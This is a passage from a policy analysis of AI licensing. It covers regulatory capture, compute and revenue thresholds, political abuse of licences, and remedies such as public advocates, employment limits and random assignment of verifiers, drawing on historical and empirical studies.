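Opponents of AI licensing often say that it would protect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which itself opposes a central regulator, argues that the greater danger probably comes from other interests whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. It notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. All of these other groups could put pressure on a licensing authority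 with a vague mandate. They would have much less to lobby for if the statute let the authority refuse a license only on grounds of catastrophic harm.

The cost of applying for a licence is a small barrier by itself. Renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million at the prices used earlier, and a $10 million application would add about 7%. Delay can cost a newcomer far more. A start-up that spends $30 million a month on staff and computing would spend $180 million during a six-month review, with nothing to sell, while an established rival could support itself by selling its existing products.

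Most of this objection no longer holds for small firms if the rules apply only above a threshold. California's main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a licence requirement that began at 10^26 operations would exempt almost every start-up. If anything, such rules favour small companies, as the oil quotas did. The FDA similarly waives the application fee for a small company's first drug.

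Firms just above a threshold are most at risk. A compliance programme costing $30 million a year is 5% of revenue for a developer with $600 million, but only 0.15% for one with $20 billion. French companies cluster at 49 employees because many legal duties begin at 50, and an AI company might likewise train a slightly smaller model or delay charging customers to stay below a threshold. Duties that grow gradually with a developer's size would reduce this effect.

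Exempting companies with low revenue also creates a safety risk, because a well-funded start-up with few sales can build a dangerous model. A better rule would apply the same safety standard to every company above the compute threshold and have the government pay for a newcomer's first tests.

Rules about existing products can entrench the leading companies even when the thresholds are fair. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would leave existing models on the market, so the companies with the best models when the pause began would face no new American competition until the pause ended.

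### Licences as a reward or a punishment

An authority can also fail by serving the politicians who control it. In September 1972 President Nixon, angry about the *Washington Post*'s Watergate coverage, was recorded saying that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. A few months later several groups, some with ties to Nixon, challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The *Post* kept both licences but spent heavily defending them, and its share price fell by more than half.

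AI models are a tempting target for the same treatment because they answer questions about politics. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release, though it has no evidence that this has happened. A developer might well comply quietly, since it could lose more money from a delay than from changing a few answers, and the public would never learn of the deal.

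Measures against one of these failures can make the other worse:

| Design | Influence of industry | A president's power to reward or punish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The president can dismiss the authority's head | Lower, if voters blame the president for a captured agency | Higher |
| Officials have wide discretion to refuse | Lower when officials are determined, higher when they are friendly | Higher |
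| Fixed numerical tests | Higher, because companies can lobby over the numbers and build models that just pass | Lower |
| Private verifiers decide | Higher where the developer chooses and pays | Lower, unless officials can easily remove a verifier |
| Written reasons and appeal to a court | Lower, though rich companies can sue more often | Lower |

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can do little to protect licensing officials from dismissal by the president, so it should worry more than usual about political abuse. That is a reason for firm criteria for refusing a licence. Officials would still need some discretion, because a developer can train a model to pass a published test without making it safe. Congress could let them demand further tests of any model, but allow them to refuse a licence only on grounds listed in the statute.

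### Remedies and their record

Publishing reasons takes little effort and helps prevent both failures, but it mostly helps people who have the time to read them. Jason and Susan Yackee examined several dozen federal rules in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) and found that agencies tended to change them in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in response to other groups. Businesses sent more comments, usually with more technical detail.

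Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy for this imbalance in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A public-interest group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies and have the same right to sue as the regulator. Other groups could compete to replace it, because the industry might capture the first group too.

Many American states have something similar for electricity and telephone prices, in the form of a publicly funded advocate for consumers. Stephen Littlechild studied Florida's from 1976 to 2002. Settlements that the advocate negotiated made up about 30% of the reviews of companies' earnings but over three-quarters of the resulting price cuts, which were worth nearly $4 billion. The advocate may have picked the cases that were easiest to win, so the figures probably overstate its effect. An AI advocate would have a harder job because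 nobody can read the danger of a model off a bill. It would need its own engineers and access to confidential test results. (It should have its main role in the authority's own proceedings, since a federal court might find that it had suffered no injury and refuse to hear its case.)

Restrictions on later employment change officials' behaviour, though partly by encouraging evasion. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied senior American officials, who face stricter limits only above a certain salary. In agencies with broad regulatory powers, they estimated that about a third of the officials affected kept their pay just below that level, giving up around 5% of what they could have earned. A ban for AI examiners should therefore depend on which applications they handled, not on their salary. It should also be short, perhaps a year, because the authority will need to recruit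 people who expect to work in the industry again.

The strongest evidence is for assigning auditors at random. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

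California could copy most of this fairly easily. The agency could collect fees from developers, assign each one a verifier from its approved list and repeat a few checks a year. Random assignment works less well with only three or four qualified verifiers, because each would soon be assigned the same developers again. Repeat checks also require a standard. A pollution inspector can measure the same chimney twice, but two good teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A second team could at least rerun the same tests on the same version of the model, which would expose a verifier that had invented results or left out bad ones.

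An authority needs its own experts to judge its verifiers and spot weak arguments from developers. The FDA's experience suggests that hiring more reviewers can make decisions both faster and better informed. The main obstacle is pay, because ordinary federal salaries stop just below $200,000 and AI researchers can earn several times that. Congress has exempted some financial regulators from the usual pay scale and could do the same for this authority. Two hundred specialists at an average cost of $600,000 would cost $120 million a year, less than renting the chips for one training run at the threshold. A levy on developers could cover this, provided that Congress set the amount in advance and developers owed it whether or not they got their licences.
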